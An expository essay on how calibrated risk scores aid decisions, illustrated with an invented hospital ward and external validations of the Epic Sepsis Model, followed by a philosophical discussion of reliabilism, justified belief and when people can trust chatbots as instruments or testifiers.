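A score's usefulness here is the loss it helps the hospital avoid. Without a score, the hospital's best policy is to treat nobody, which gives a loss of 72 units, compared with 92 for treating everybody. Taking either score at face value also gives a loss of 72. But a hospital with a record of past patients can read "8%" as 20% and "2%" as 4%, and the two-level score then reduces the loss by 25 units. Remapping the flat score does not reduce the loss, because every patient has the same score.

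The two-level score is useful because it ranks patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.50 for the flat score. But its ECE is 0.045 and the flat score's is 0, so a hospital that chose by ECE alone would buy the flat score, which is useless for ranking patients.

A calibrated score also lets a doctor act on the number as it stands. A doctor who sees "8%" on the two-level score and believes 8% has a credence that is far too low. A colleague who has studied the record sees the same "8%" but believes 20%, which matches the frequency. Whether a doctor's credence is justified therefore depends on both the score and how she reads it.

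### What calibration guarantees

If predictions are perfectly calibrated, acting on each one as if it were the true risk provably gives the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only those predictions.

To prove this, we can consider all the patients who receive the same prediction p. A rule that uses only the predictions can't distinguish between them, so it must treat all of them, none of them or a random share. Because the predictions are calibrated, a share p of the group is ill. Treating everyone gives an average loss of 1 − p per patient, treating no one gives 9p, and treating a random share gives something in between. A doctor who takes p as the probability of illness compares 1 − p with 9p and picks the option with the lower loss. This is the best possible choice in every such group, so no other rule based only on the predictions can do better overall. The same proof works for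 any losses and any number of options.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with another, "no surprises". A hospital that trusts the two-level score expects 3.5 ill patients and a loss of 31.5, but its actual loss is 72. If it trusts the flat score instead, it correctly expects a loss of 72. This matters because a hospital may learn its patients' true outcomes late or never, as *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out, so it needs to be able to work out its losses in advance.

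The converse of the theorem also holds. If patients who receive a prediction of p are ill at a different rate q, anyone whose threshold for acting lies between p and q will make the wrong choice for them. The ward's threshold of 10% lies between 8% and 20%. Foster and Vohra used this property to characterise perfect calibration. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision-maker could do better by remapping its predictions.

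The guarantee covers only rules that use the predictions alone. Suppose the hospital uses the flat, calibrated score, but a doctor can identify the high-risk patients at the bedside. The loss is 72 if she defers to the score and 47 if she relies on her own judgment. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that people can safely treat calibration as a reason to trust a model's predictions only if they have no relevant information beyond the information available to the model. People often put a doctor in charge because they expect her to know more. In such cases, Hullman and colleagues would prefer a prediction that is calibrated given both the model's estimate and the doctor's.

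### What miscalibration costs

ECE is a poor guide to how much harm a score's miscalibration does. Suppose that missing a case on the ward did 19 units of harm instead of 9, which would lower the threshold for treatment to 5%. Doctors who took the two-level score at face value would then treat the 25 high-risk patients, as they would after remapping it. The miscalibration would therefore do no harm, even though the ECE would still be 0.045.

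Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), which instead measures miscalibration by its cost to the decision-maker. For a single decision, they calculate how much the average payoff rises from acting on the remapped predictions rather than the original ones. CDL is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Dividing the ward's costs by 9 fits its decision into that range. The gain is then 25 / (9 × 100), or about 0.028 per patient, so the two-level score's CDL is at least that.

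Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

For the two-level score, these limits are 0.002 and 0.09, so an ECE of 0.045 is compatible with worst-case losses that differ by a factor of more than 40. CDL tends to be much smaller than ECE when a score takes many values and each is slightly wrong, because any given threshold lies between the predicted and actual rates for only a few of those values.

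A forecaster can also show how bad things get at the other end of the range. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, imagine one who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, which all turn out dry, and 49.99% on the other half, which all turn out wet. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% is wrong every day. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, remapping the forecasts would raise her average payoff from 0 to 1, which is about twice the ECE of 0.5001. (Hartline and colleagues state the upper limit as ECE rather than twice ECE, but their own example exceeds it.)

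They use the example to criticise a different group of measures. Smooth calibration error gives nearly equal predictions nearly equal weight, so a tiny change in a prediction cannot change the result much. It is closely related to the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. Here that distance is only 0.01 percentage points, because changing every forecast to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated. By these measures the forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated, yet anyone with a threshold of 50% would be better off doing the opposite of what the forecasts imply.

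Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to each prediction, which requires no record of outcomes. The noise mixes the wet days with the dry ones, so each published number is close to the true frequency for the days that receive it. If the distance to calibration is ε, the noisy predictions have an ECE and a CDL of the order of √ε, and no method of this kind does better. However, the noise destroys most of the information in the original forecasts. Without the noise, a user with a record of past weather could have swapped the two forecasts and been right every day.

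CDL can be hard for a hospital to measure because a real score may give every patient a slightly different number. Each group then holds one patient, whose outcome doesn't reveal the group's rate of illness. Gopalan and colleagues note that no finite number of patients is enough to estimate CDL if the hospital allows every remapping. They show that the problem remains even if it allows only gentle remappings, which keep similar scores similar. The problem becomes manageable if the hospital allows only monotone remappings, which never reverse the order of two patients, such as the change from 8% and 2% to 20% and 4%.

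They also show that a standard procedure, pool adjacent violators, finds a remapping that comes close to the best monotone one for every proper loss at once. The procedure sorts patients by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group was ill less often than the group below it, the procedure merges the two and gives them their combined rate of illness. A hospital can therefore repair its score before deciding how heavily to weigh a missed case, as long as the score ranks patients sensibly.

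### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their retrospective cohort study covered December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

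Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) tabulate the results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, it caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the researchers' conclusion that the model had "poor discrimination and calibration".

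Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Part of the gap between the two AUROCs may therefore come from disagreement about which patients had sepsis, a question that must be settled before calibration can be tested.

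A score this weak can still be useful. Out of 1,000 stays like those in the study, about 66 would involve sepsis, and the model would catch 22, miss 44 and raise 159 false alarms. With the ward's invented penalties of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, treating the flagged patients would give a total penalty of 159 + 44 × 9 = 555, compared with 66 × 9 = 594 for treating nobody. If the penalty for a missed case were 7, the totals would be 467 and 462, and the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off. Both comparisons overstate the model's benefit because they assume that doctors would otherwise do nothing, when doctors often recognise sepsis without help.

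Patel and colleagues pooled the 2021 result with results from two other studies and got an AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, setting the alert threshold in each system so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table applies the ward's costs to their results.

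| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Units saved per 100 flagged patients | 30 | 160 | 150 | 100 |

The new version ranks patients much better than the old one, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. Its AUROCs are still high, between 0.80 and 0.90, when the test includes only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. This is better evidence of usefulness because it shows that the model often identifies patients before doctors act on a suspicion of sepsis.

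But the score is hard to interpret, because the researchers say only that it reflects a patient's risk. A doctor who read it as a percentage would expect at least 35% of flagged patients at MetroHealth to have sepsis, but only 20% did. That reading would be too high at all four systems, by at least 1 percentage point at Michigan and at least 15 at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could also catch far more or far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, and a hospital would need to do the same to remap the scores.

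The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. It also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. An alert might prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction count as correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

### One patient in many groups

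Everything so far concerns averages. Zhao and colleagues caution against reading the guarantee of calibration as a promise about any individual decision. Take one of the 25 high-risk patients on the ward. She is 84 and takes no drugs that suppress the immune system. The remapped score puts her risk at 20%, but the hospital's records suggest other numbers:

- Of all 25 patients with her score, 5 were ill (20%).
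- Of the 15 who took no such drugs, 1 was ill (7%).
- Of the 8 who were over 80, 3 were ill (38%).
- Of the 4 who were over 80 and took no such drugs, 1 was ill (25%).

A doctor who goes by the patient's age alone should treat her, but one who goes by the drugs alone should not. The narrowest group has only four members, so although it seems the natural choice, one more case would have raised its rate to 50% and one fewer would have lowered it to 0%. Adding more details would eventually leave a group containing only this patient.

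This is the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and something has to determine which rate is her probability. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every theory of probability meant to guide belief faces this problem, so a hospital cannot avoid it by adopting a different view of what a risk score means.

Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem to challenge a common argument about fairness, which holds that if a score is calibrated separately for, say, Black and white patients, it means the same thing for a patient of either race. She objects that each patient also belongs to other groups, and a score calibrated within each race may be miscalibrated within those. In fact, any imperfect score must be miscalibrated in some group, because one can always define a group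 made up of the people it gets wrong. Anyone who infers what the score means for a patient from its calibration within her race must therefore show that race is the right group, and Hu argues that proponents have not done so. Adding that the score means the same "on average" does not help, because someone still has to choose which group to average over.

The objection can be made with a group that doctors can identify in advance. The 84-year-old's doctor can see her age and her prescriptions, and the calibrated 20% is wrong both for patients who take the drugs and for those who don't. Nobody could detect this error from a log that contained only scores and outcomes. The group of people whom the score gets wrong is a weak example, because nobody can identify its members until the outcomes are known, so no doctor could use it.

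### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses part of this problem. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) motivates it with a disease score that is calibrated for the whole population but not for a small set of patients with a particular medical history.

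To achieve multicalibration, a programmer searches for a group in which patients with a given score were ill more or less often than the score implies, changes their scores to match the observed rate, and repeats. On the ward, 4 of the 10 high-risk patients who took immune-suppressing drugs were ill. The programmer would raise their scores from 20% to 40% and lower those of the other 15 high-risk patients to 7%. The hospital would then treat 10 patients instead of 25, cutting its loss from 47 to 42. Each change lowers the Brier score by the square of the change in risk score times the group's share of all patients, which is 0.2² × 0.1 = 0.004 for the patients on the drugs. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so a search limited to sizeable gaps in sizeable groups must end.

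Multicalibration therefore makes the score more informative as well as better calibrated. Gopalan and Hu report that if the collection of groups is rich enough, decisions based on a multicalibrated score are about as good as those of any rule in a large benchmark class, however the hospital weighs different kinds of error.

Someone still has to choose the groups, and each must be large enough for its rate to be measurable. Two scores can both pass the test for every chosen group and still give the 84-year-old very different risks.

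### Reconciling two models that disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose a way to settle such disputes. Suppose the proportions on the ward hold among many thousands of high-risk patients, so that the hospital can measure rates accurately. One model predicts risk from the drugs and another from age, and both are calibrated. The hospital then proceeds like this:

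1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance, here 15 percentage points. If there are almost none, stop.
2. Split these patients according to which model gives the higher number, and take the larger group.
3. Measure how many of that group were ill. The two models' average predictions for the group differ by more than 15 points, so at least one must be wrong by more than 7.5.
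4. Shift the predictions of the model that is further off until their average matches the measured rate.
5. Return to the beginning with the corrected model.

| | Actual rate | Drug model, before and after | Age model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, over 80 | 50% | 40%, 40% | 38%, 38% |
| Drugs, 80 or under | 33% | 40%, 40% | 12%, 33% |
| No drugs, over 80 | 25% | 7%, 25% | 38%, 38% |
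| No drugs, 80 or under | 0% | 7%, 7% | 12%, 12% |

The hospital first corrects the age model for younger patients on the drugs, and then the drug model for older patients not on them. Every correction lowers the Brier score of one of the models, so the process must end, and it can only end when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Before the corrections, the drug model implied that the 84-year-old should go untreated, and the age model implied that she should be treated. Now both put her risk above 10%. Roth and colleagues conclude that whenever two equally accurate models differ substantially, their disagreement shows how to build a better one.

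Models that nearly agree may still lead to different treatment decisions. For patients aged 80 or under who take no drugs, the models give 7% and 12%. The difference is well within the tolerance, but only the 12% is above the treatment threshold. None of these patients was ill, so both models are wrong about them. A smaller tolerance would expose the mistake, but it would require more data, and the tolerance could never be zero.

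Roth and colleagues discuss a related complaint from Kasey, an imaginary person among the 1% about whom two reconciled models still disagree, who gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They reply that such people are few enough that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them. The second suggestion works for someone seeking parole or cheaper insurance. It helps less on a hospital ward, because nobody yet knows whether a patient is ill and needs the higher prediction or is well and needs the lower one.

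They also say explicitly that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, not that they will be right. Each of the 25 high-risk patients may have had a 20% chance of being ill, or five may have been certain to be ill and the other twenty certain to be well. If nothing in the records distinguishes the five, no set of outcomes could show which description is right. The models may also agree only because both ignore something. If the doctor notices that the 84-year-old has become confused since the morning, and neither model uses that observation, their agreement is no reason to disregard it. On Tang's account of justified credence, her credence should match the probability given everything she has taken into account, but no hospital has records of enough patients like this one to establish that probability.

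## Reliable sources that the believer has no reason to trust

A doctor who notices something no model has used has a reason for her belief but no record to support it. Philosophers have imagined the opposite case, in which someone has an excellent record but no reason to trust it.

Laurence BonJour introduced the case of Norman in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. No image or voice comes with the belief. BonJour holds that Norman is not justified in believing it.

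*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes Keith Lehrer's 1990 case of Mr Truetemp in full. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Truetemp's head, which cause him to have accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp does not know about the device. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never checks a thermometer. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer says that he surely does not know it.

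The argument against reliabilism runs as follows:

1. A highly reliable process produced the belief.
2. If reliability were sufficient for justification, the belief would be justified.
3. The belief is not justified.
4. Reliability is therefore not sufficient for justification.

BonJour supports the third step with a general view called internalism. By his definition, quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013), a theory is internalist if it requires everything that justifies a person's belief to be cognitively accessible to that person. Externalists, including reliabilists, allow facts that the believer does not grasp to justify a belief. Lehrer's own conclusion is about knowledge, and a reliabilist could agree that Truetemp does not know the temperature and still call his belief justified. The case therefore counts against reliabilism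 about justification only if Truetemp's belief is unjustified.

No test of Truetemp's outputs would reveal the problem. A tester who compared his thoughts with a thermometer for a year would find hardly any errors. She could then use him as a thermometer. In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) defines this as using someone's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. She would be justified in believing that it is 104 degrees because she has seen the record of his accuracy, which Truetemp himself has never seen.

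### Where the replies strain

In 1979 Goldman added a condition to his theory that may help with Norman's case. A belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Suppose Alice sees a vase that looks red, and a friend tells her it is a white vase under red lights. Believing her friend is a reliable process that would make her stop believing the vase is red, so she is no longer justified in believing it. In 1986 Goldman briefly suggested that something similar defeats Norman's belief.

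Norman's other process would presumably be reflection. But BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against clairvoyance, so it is unclear why reflection should change his mind. If Norman should change his mind merely because he has no evidence for clairvoyance, Goldman's condition starts to require a reason that the believer can give, which is what BonJour wanted.

The condition can also count clearly justified beliefs as unjustified. Beddor argued in 2015 that it confuses what would happen if someone used a process with whether she is justified now. Suppose a nurse believes that the drug handbook on her desk is closed. Reading it is a reliable process that would make her stop believing this, but her current belief is still justified.

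Alvin Plantinga's theory adds a requirement about where the process came from. On his account, a belief has warrant when it comes from faculties working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design that successfully aims at truth. If Norman acquired clairvoyance by accident, his belief lacks warrant because the faculty has no such design. Jack Lyons similarly holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a cognitive system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. He thinks readers imagine that Norman got his power from radioactive waste or a surgical prank.

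Truetemp is harder for Plantinga, because a surgeon designed the device to produce true thoughts and it works as intended. A commenter on the blog post *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (2010) argues that Truetemp's beliefs therefore have warrant on Plantinga's account, at least in a strong enough version of the example. Lyons avoids that result, but he would have to accept the beliefs of a second Norman who was born with clairvoyance and developed it through learning, even if this Norman also had no reason to trust it.

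*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* offers two further diagnoses. Truetemp never acquired a skill, as an archer does through practice and instruction, and he shows neither curiosity nor conscientiousness about his odd thoughts. The surgery caused his lack of curiosity, so he is not to blame for it, but he still lacks the virtue. But the demand for a practised skill seems too strong, because few people train themselves to see or remember, and the paper lists perception and memory among the natural capacities that count as virtues.

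A reliabilist can also accept that Norman and Truetemp are justified. James Beebe's 2004 paper *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* made this easier to accept by arguing that Lehrer's case leaves out the extensive neural and cognitive adjustment a working new sense would require. Readers who imagine only a device implanted under the scalp overlook this adjustment. But if it includes Truetemp noticing that his thoughts about the temperature turn out to be right, he has a reason to trust them, and the case no longer tests whether reliability alone is enough for justification.

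Those who accept the verdict also need to explain why so many people reject it. Goldman later proposed that people keep mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, based on their experience of which ones work. Clairvoyance resembles disapproved processes such as extrasensory perception, so people call Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power is reliable. This may explain the intuition, but it doesn't show whether the intuition is correct. It could also make the verdict depend on who is judging. Two neighbours might judge the same parent differently because one has chatbots on her approved list and the other has them on her disapproved list.

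Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. *Spectrum Epistemology* looks for a compromise, on which Norman's belief has some legitimacy because a reliable process produced it, but not enough to be justified. Since justification comes in degrees, a reliabilist can accept this compromise with little difficulty, but it is harder to accept for anyone who wants to treat a good record as all there is to justification.

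### The new evil demon

A case from the 1980s is meant to show that reliability is not necessary for justification, just as Norman and Truetemp are meant to show that it is not sufficient. In this case, people have experiences exactly like ours, but a demon produces all of them. They seem to see tables and trees, but none are there. Their perception is unreliable, so a simple reliabilist must call their beliefs unjustified. Yet they respond to their experiences in the same way we do. If we are justified in believing that there is a table in front of us, it seems that they are too.

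Juan Comesaña answers that "justified" has two readings. The victims' way of forming beliefs is reliable in our world and unreliable in theirs, so they are justified on one reading but not on the other. Other reliabilists, such as Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham, judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions, which do not include demons. Timothy Williamson rejects the premise that the victims have the same evidence as we do. He suggests that a person's evidence is what she knows, and the victims know less than we do. Philosophers who agree with him usually add that the victims are blameless or excusable, though not justified.

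Suppose two parents read the same careful report on a medical chatbot and then open what looks like the same app. One gets the real chatbot, and the other gets a counterfeit that gives wrong doses. The parents have behaved equally well, but only one has a reliable source. "Normal conditions" are hard to specify here, because a product released last month has too short a history to establish what is normal for it. A reliabilist may do better to say that both parents used the same generally reliable method, trusting an app that has passed a sound test. That answer depends on describing their method broadly.

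### Which record counts

The event that produces a belief can belong to many types of process. In an example from Conee and Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. He has used perception, vision, and the visual recognition of maples on sunny afternoons, and each of these types has its own success rate. The generality problem for reliabilists is to say which rate determines whether Smith is justified.

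It arises for a single answer from a chatbot. Suppose a parent asks, "How much fever syrup for a 20-kilogram child?" and the chatbot answers ten millilitres, as it always does to this wording. The shop sells two strengths of syrup. Ten millilitres is right for the weaker one and twice the right dose for the stronger one. The parent has the weaker one but does not know that strength matters. These are invented test results:

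| Type of process | Answers tested | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Asking this model anything | 100,000 | 93% |
| Asking it a medical question | 2,000 | 82% |
| Asking it in this wording | 50 | 56% |
| Asking it in this wording, with the weaker syrup | 28 | 100% |

Goldman said only that justification requires a success rate well above half. If the required rate is 80%, the parent's belief is justified on the first, second and fourth rows but not on the third.

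Several reliabilists have proposed ways to choose a row, and these lead to different choices. Erik Olsson relies on how ordinary people classify things. In experiments by Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". If people classify ways of forming beliefs as uniformly, they would probably say that the parent "asked a chatbot", which corresponds to the first row. But that description leaves out a defect in the question that makes the answer little better than a coin toss.

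Beebe starts with the broadest type of information processing and keeps dividing it until no further division would change the success rate. For this parent, that seems to lead to the fourth row. The 22 parents in the test who had the stronger syrup used the same wording and got the same answer, but their success rate was 0%. The process behind a belief would then be perfectly reliable if the belief was true and perfectly unreliable if it was false. Dutant and Olsson objected in 2013 that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability equivalent to truth.

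Lyons includes only factors that affect the processing itself, such as the light by which someone sees. The parent's wording affects how the chatbot processes her question, but the strength of the syrup in her cupboard does not. His approach, extended to chatbots, would therefore favour the third row. Applying it properly would require knowing which features of a question change the processing inside the model, and a log of answers does not show that directly.

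Other reliabilists reply that every theory of justified belief has this problem. Comesaña points out that any such theory must say what a belief is based on, and argues that this raises the same difficulty. Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can conclude that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe it. But his conclusion is weaker for a shot from the far end of the court, because he has only watched her take a certain range of shots. A buyer who has seen only the 93% figure is in a similar position when she asks about syrup.

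The hospital faces a closely related problem, the reference class problem, when it chooses a group for its 84-year-old patient. Matthew Frise observes that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist must also say which years count when measuring reliability. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and last month's test results may then apply to a process that no longer exists.

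### The cup of espresso

A reliabilist who solves all these problems must still explain why anyone should care whether a true belief came from a reliable source, a question Zagzebski raises in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*. Reliability isn't good in itself, since a tap that drips reliably is no better for it. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but the espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. If reliability is good only because it leads to true beliefs, then a belief that is already true gains nothing from having a reliable source. This is called the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability.

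Two parents each give their child the right dose of medicine, one after asking a reliable chatbot and the other after reading a horoscope. Both parents' beliefs about the dose are true, and both children recover. If warrant is just reliability, and reliability matters only as a means to truth, then the first parent's belief is no better than the second's. Warrant then seems to be one more kind of usefulness, that of a source for getting truths.

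Reliabilists can accept part of this and still distinguish reliability from usefulness. A source whose false answers leave the child better off is useful but unreliable. Reliability also matters because the parent has to decide before she knows whether the answer is true. Even if the two parents end up with equal results, their expected results differ greatly when they decide. If a right dose gains one unit, a wrong one loses two, and the chatbot is right 82% of the time, acting on its answer gains 0.46 units on average. If the horoscope amounts to a random choice among five doses, acting on it loses 1.4 units on average.

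Some reliabilists, including Goldman and Olsson, also argue that a person who got one truth from a reliable source is likely to get more. Over her next 50 medical questions, the first parent can expect 41 right answers from the chatbot, while the second can expect 10 from the horoscope. This shows why it is good to have a reliable source, but that value does not seem to belong to the belief itself. If the chatbot shut down tomorrow, the first parent's true belief about tonight's dose would be no worse.

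Wayne Riggs and John Greco locate the extra value in the believer, who deserves credit for reaching the truth. Ernest Sosa similarly holds that when a person knows something, reaching the truth is her own doing. Zagzebski thinks this works only if we stop treating beliefs as a person's products, like coffee from a machine, because giving the machine credit does not improve the coffee. She instead compares believing to acting, and argues that a love of truth can make a belief better just as a good motive can make an act better.

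If she is right, a parent who wants the right answer and so checks the chatbot's record can have a better true belief than one who copies the number without thinking. The credit belongs to the parent. Whether a chatbot could earn any credit depends on whether it has motives, and its record of right answers does not settle that. Sosa's *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense* gives an example that fits this view. If Big Brother brainwashed everyone into believing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, this would not be entirely good, even if every word were true.

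The swamping problem also applies to BonJour's view. Zagzebski quotes him as saying that justification is valuable only as a means to truth. If so, a reason the believer can give adds no more value to a true belief than a reliable source does. Anyone who thinks warrant is worth having for its own sake needs to explain where the extra value comes from, whatever they conclude about Norman.

### With and without a published record

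A parent who blindly believes a reliable chatbot resembles Truetemp. She gets true answers from a process she can't inspect, and she doesn't know how often it goes wrong. Few real users are this ignorant. Most have heard other people's opinions of a chatbot or have caught it in a few mistakes, so they have some evidence, though weak, about how reliable it is.

A sound published record changes the position of such a user more than it changes the answers she gets.

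| | A simple reliabilist's verdict | An internalist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable chatbot, no record read | Justified | Not justified |
| Reliable chatbot, sound record read | Justified | Justified |
| Unreliable counterfeit, sound record of the real chatbot read | Not justified | Justified |

The two theories agree only in the second row, which is a good practical reason to publish records and to read them. The agreement depends on the record covering the right questions. The 93% for all questions gives the parent some reason to believe an answer about syrup, but if she also knows about the 56% for her own wording, she no longer has a good reason to believe it.

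Without a published record, a user might try to make her own, and can easily go wrong. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and so the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Each step seems to use a process that a reliabilist accepts, but she has never checked the tank in any other way. A parent does much the same thing if she asks a chatbot 50 questions and then has it mark its own answers.

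On one diagnosis, Roxanne's mistake is that her investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge. By that standard, asking the chatbot to mark its own answers is slightly better, since it might flag some errors. But any mistake it repeats when marking will go unnoticed, so the parent needs a separate source, such as a pharmacist or the leaflet. The problem affects reliabilism and any other theory on which people can be justified in trusting a source before they have reason to think it reliable. Theories that forbid this seem to lead to widespread scepticism.

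### Instrument or testifier

People usually justify relying on a thermometer differently from how they justify relying on a pharmacist. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists' reliance on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, fits neither pattern. He also thinks that a track record alone cannot justify this reliance.

In his view, a record of good test results is not enough, because the test may not resemble the conditions in which the model is used. Several models can do equally well on the same test but behave very differently in use. In many fields, rare events are also common enough taken together that a test set will miss many of them. Scientists could deal with this if they understood when a model would fail, but they cannot interpret what it has learned well enough to predict that.

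People do not have to understand how an instrument works to have reason to trust it. Galileo improved his telescopes when nobody could properly explain refraction. Duede says that astronomers could still trust them because a physical process connected the object to the image, and astronomers could establish the conditions in which it worked consistently. A deep learning model's output comes from a calculation, and no such process links it directly to the world. Scientists also trust calculations such as computer simulations, but they know the principles behind them and when those principles apply. They do not know this for what a neural network has learned.

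Human experts are also opaque in a way, since nobody can look inside a mathematician's head, but a mathematician can produce a proof. A physicist who cannot follow it may rely on the mathematician's reputation and on peer review, because these indicate that a good proof exists and that other people can check it. Duede borrows John Hardwig's point that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Duede argues that even if a neural network has reasons for its output, nobody can evaluate them.

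He nevertheless believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and concludes that philosophers need a new account of how. Computational reliabilism, which Duran defends, is one candidate. His case against records is strongest when a model meets situations unlike those in its tests, and weaker when testers keep sampling the kinds of questions users ask. Chatbots can also print reasons that a user can check. If the chatbot shows how it got from the child's weight to ten millilitres, the parent can compare the strength it assumed with the label on her bottle. If they match, she has her own reason to accept the dose, whether or not the printed steps produced the answer.

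Philosophers who ask whether a chatbot is an instrument or a testifier usually look for some property in the machine. Most accounts require a testifier to have beliefs, intentions or responsibility. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, call machines' verbal outputs "quasi-testimony", partly because machines make different kinds of errors from people and lack moral worth. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, prefers to keep the concept of testimony unchanged and to reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers where the comparison helps.

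Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who believes exactly what the chatbot tells her regards it as a testifier, while one who uses the output as a clue to something else regards it as an instrument. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast, and when it shows 1:55 he believes it is about 1:45. The clock is always wrong by about the same amount, and he knows how to correct it. He treated ChatGPT similarly when it translated philosophy into Japanese. It often chose the wrong word for "reliabilism", but he had learned its usual mistakes and could put in the right word.

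The right measure of a source depends on how it is used. The doctor who believed a risk score of "8%" took it as testimony, so she needed it to be calibrated. Her colleague used the score as an instrument and read "8%" as 20%. This works without calibration as long as the score's errors are stable and there is a record to learn them from.

Iizuka also considers users who take answers at face value but reject some of them. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and its user correctly tells true answers from false ones 90% of the time. Of 100 answers, she believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 54 of her 58 beliefs, or 93%, are true. If a is the chatbot's reliability and b is the user's skill, the share of her beliefs that are true is

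ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If her skill were 50%, no better than guessing, her beliefs would be right only 60% of the time, the same as the chatbot's answers. Iizuka warned that nobody yet knew how well people could filter AI outputs, because an AI's false answers may not show the signs people have learned to notice in each other. A parent who has no idea what a normal dose looks like is probably close to guessing. She cannot treat the chatbot as an instrument either, unless she knows the direction of its errors.

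Hila argues that language models approximate reliable transmission without reflective justification, which suggests where such a parent's justification might come from. If a chatbot passes on what pharmacologists have established, she is at the end of a chain that starts with people who have the evidence. Freiman and Miller quote a similar example from Elizabeth Fricker, in which a passenger who learns that a machine is announcing the departure times can go on believing them because the machine relays what is known. How well a chatbot does this has to be tested, and for the parent's wording it was right only 56% of the time.

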